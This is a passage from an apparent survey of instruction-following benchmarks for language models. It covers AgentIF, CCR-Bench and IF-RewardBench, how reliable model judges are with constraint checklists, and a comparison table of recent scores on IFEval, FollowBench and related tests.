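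An AgentIF instruction might forbid certain tools, require special marks around file names, or set a rule that applies only if the response contains a table. Another constraint requires an abstract of at least 100 words. To check it, a model extracts the abstract and a program counts its words.

In the 2025 tests, no model followed more than 27.2% of the instructions completely, and almost no response to an instruction longer than 6,000 words met every constraint. The better models met well over half of the plainly stated constraints, but only 35% to 41% of those that depended on a condition. To find out why, Qi and colleagues took the conditional constraints that four models had failed and rewrote them so that they always applied. The model then complied in more than 30% of these cases, so it had originally been wrong about whether the condition applied.

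AgentIF is hard, but it doesn't separate models especially well. Llama 3.1 8B met 53.6% of the constraints, only six points below the top scorer, OpenAI's o1-mini. Some failures may come from conflicting constraints or from errors by the judge, GPT-4o. The benchmark's system prompts are real, but GPT-4o drafted the user requests and people then rewrote them.

Xue, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CCR-Bench*, chose only difficult material because, they say, current models' ability to handle simple instructions "approaches perfection". They give no measurement to support this, but it fits the high scores on the Self-Instruct test instructions. Their benchmark has 174 items in three groups. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro added two to six closely connected constraints to 64 difficult requests, and experts edited the results. The second has 70 multi-step tasks, such as booking a flight with a set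 of tools, in which the model may have to work out when to start a secondary procedure. The third has 40 tasks from medical work.

OpenAI's o3-mini met every constraint on 16.6% of the 64 difficult requests, the highest share of any model, and met 75.5% of the individual constraints. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best in the other two groups, with 70% of the multi-step tasks and 41.5% of the medical ones. These results leave plenty of room for better models, but the groups are small. The 16.6% score amounts to about 11 requests, and the next model averaged only about half a request fewer over repeated scoring.

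### Judges with checklists

Most of these benchmarks need a model to judge the constraints that programs can't check. *IF-RewardBench* tests how well models do this. People labelled whether 6,011 responses met each constraint on a checklist, and the researchers compared the labels with the verdicts of various models. The responses met about 75% of the constraints, so a judge that always answered yes would be right about three-quarters of the time without catching any violations.

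The benchmark therefore reports separate F1 scores for met and violated constraints. For violations, precision is the share of reported violations that are real, and recall is the share of real violations that the judge reports. The table also gives Kendall's correlation, which measures how well a judge ranks several responses to the same instruction. It is 1 when the judge's ranking matches the human labels on every pair and 0 when the two are unrelated.

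| Judge | F1, constraints met | F1, violations | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who had not made the labels | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |

All the judges are much better at confirming that a response meets a constraint than at noticing that it doesn't, and even people find violations harder to spot. A checklist still helps, as GPT-5-mini's correlation was 0.519 when it worked through the constraints and 0.456 when it compared whole responses.

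Judges did worst on constraints of style and situation, which programs can't check in their place. They also did worse when instructions had more constraints and when responses came from stronger models, so benchmarks that test the best models on long instructions are the hardest for them to judge.

When a response has to meet every constraint, the judge's errors matter more on long checklists. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the constraints that a response has met, and its errors are independent. A perfect response then passes a three-item checklist 86% of the time ($0.95^3$), but a 12-item checklist only 54% of the time ($0.95^{12}$). A low score on a benchmark like AgentIF could therefore be partly due to judge errors. Violations that the judge misses raise scores, so the net effect isn't clear without human checks.

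### Scores in 2026

*SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training small models to follow instructions, reports some of the most recent scores on IFEval, FollowBench and AgentIF. The table combines these with scores from the benchmarks' own papers. The 2024 and 2025 scores are for older models, so the best current models would probably do better.

| Benchmark | Source of instructions | Items | Constraints per item | Scoring | Best recent score |
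|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Researchers and models | 541 | 1.5 | Program | 89.1% of prompts (Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026) |
| IFBench | Mostly real requests with added constraints | 300 | 1 or 2 | Program | 54.1% (Llama 3.1 8B after special training, July 2025; OpenAI's o3 scored higher) |
| FollowBench | Existing datasets, people and GPT-4 | 820 | 1 to 5 | Program and judge | 70.4% of instructions (GPT-4o, May 2026) |
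| ComplexBench | People, from real and benchmark instructions | 1,150 | 4.2 | Program and judge | – |
| RealInstruct | ShareGPT users | 302 | 3.5 | Judge | Under 79% of requests (GPT-4, October 2024) |
| WildBench | WildChat users | 1,024 | 5 to 10 checklist questions | Judge | – |
| AgentIF | Real system prompts, drafted requests | 707 | 11.9 | Program and judge | 66.1% of constraints (Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026) |
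| CCR-Bench, difficult requests | Public datasets, with constraints by Gemini | 64 | 2 to 6 | Program and judge | 16.6% of requests (o3-mini, March 2026) |

IFEval can no longer distinguish strong models from small ones trained for such tests. VERIF-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model specialised in instruction following, scored 87.1%. Its two-point gap with Claude Opus 4.7 could easily be due to chance, but the same two models are 12 points apart on FollowBench and 9.5 on AgentIF.

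FollowBench may have stopped distinguishing the strongest models long before any of them came close to 100%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9% on it, slightly below GPT-4o, a model from 2024. GPT-4 had averaged 73.4% in the original study, which also used it as the judge. Models have clearly improved on IFEval since then, so changes of judge, judging errors and faulty items are more likely explanations for these scores than a lack of progress at following instructions.

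Researchers often run several of these tests together. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (August 2026) uses IFEval and IFBench for constraints that a program can check, and FollowBench for those it can't. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, judges the FollowBench responses.
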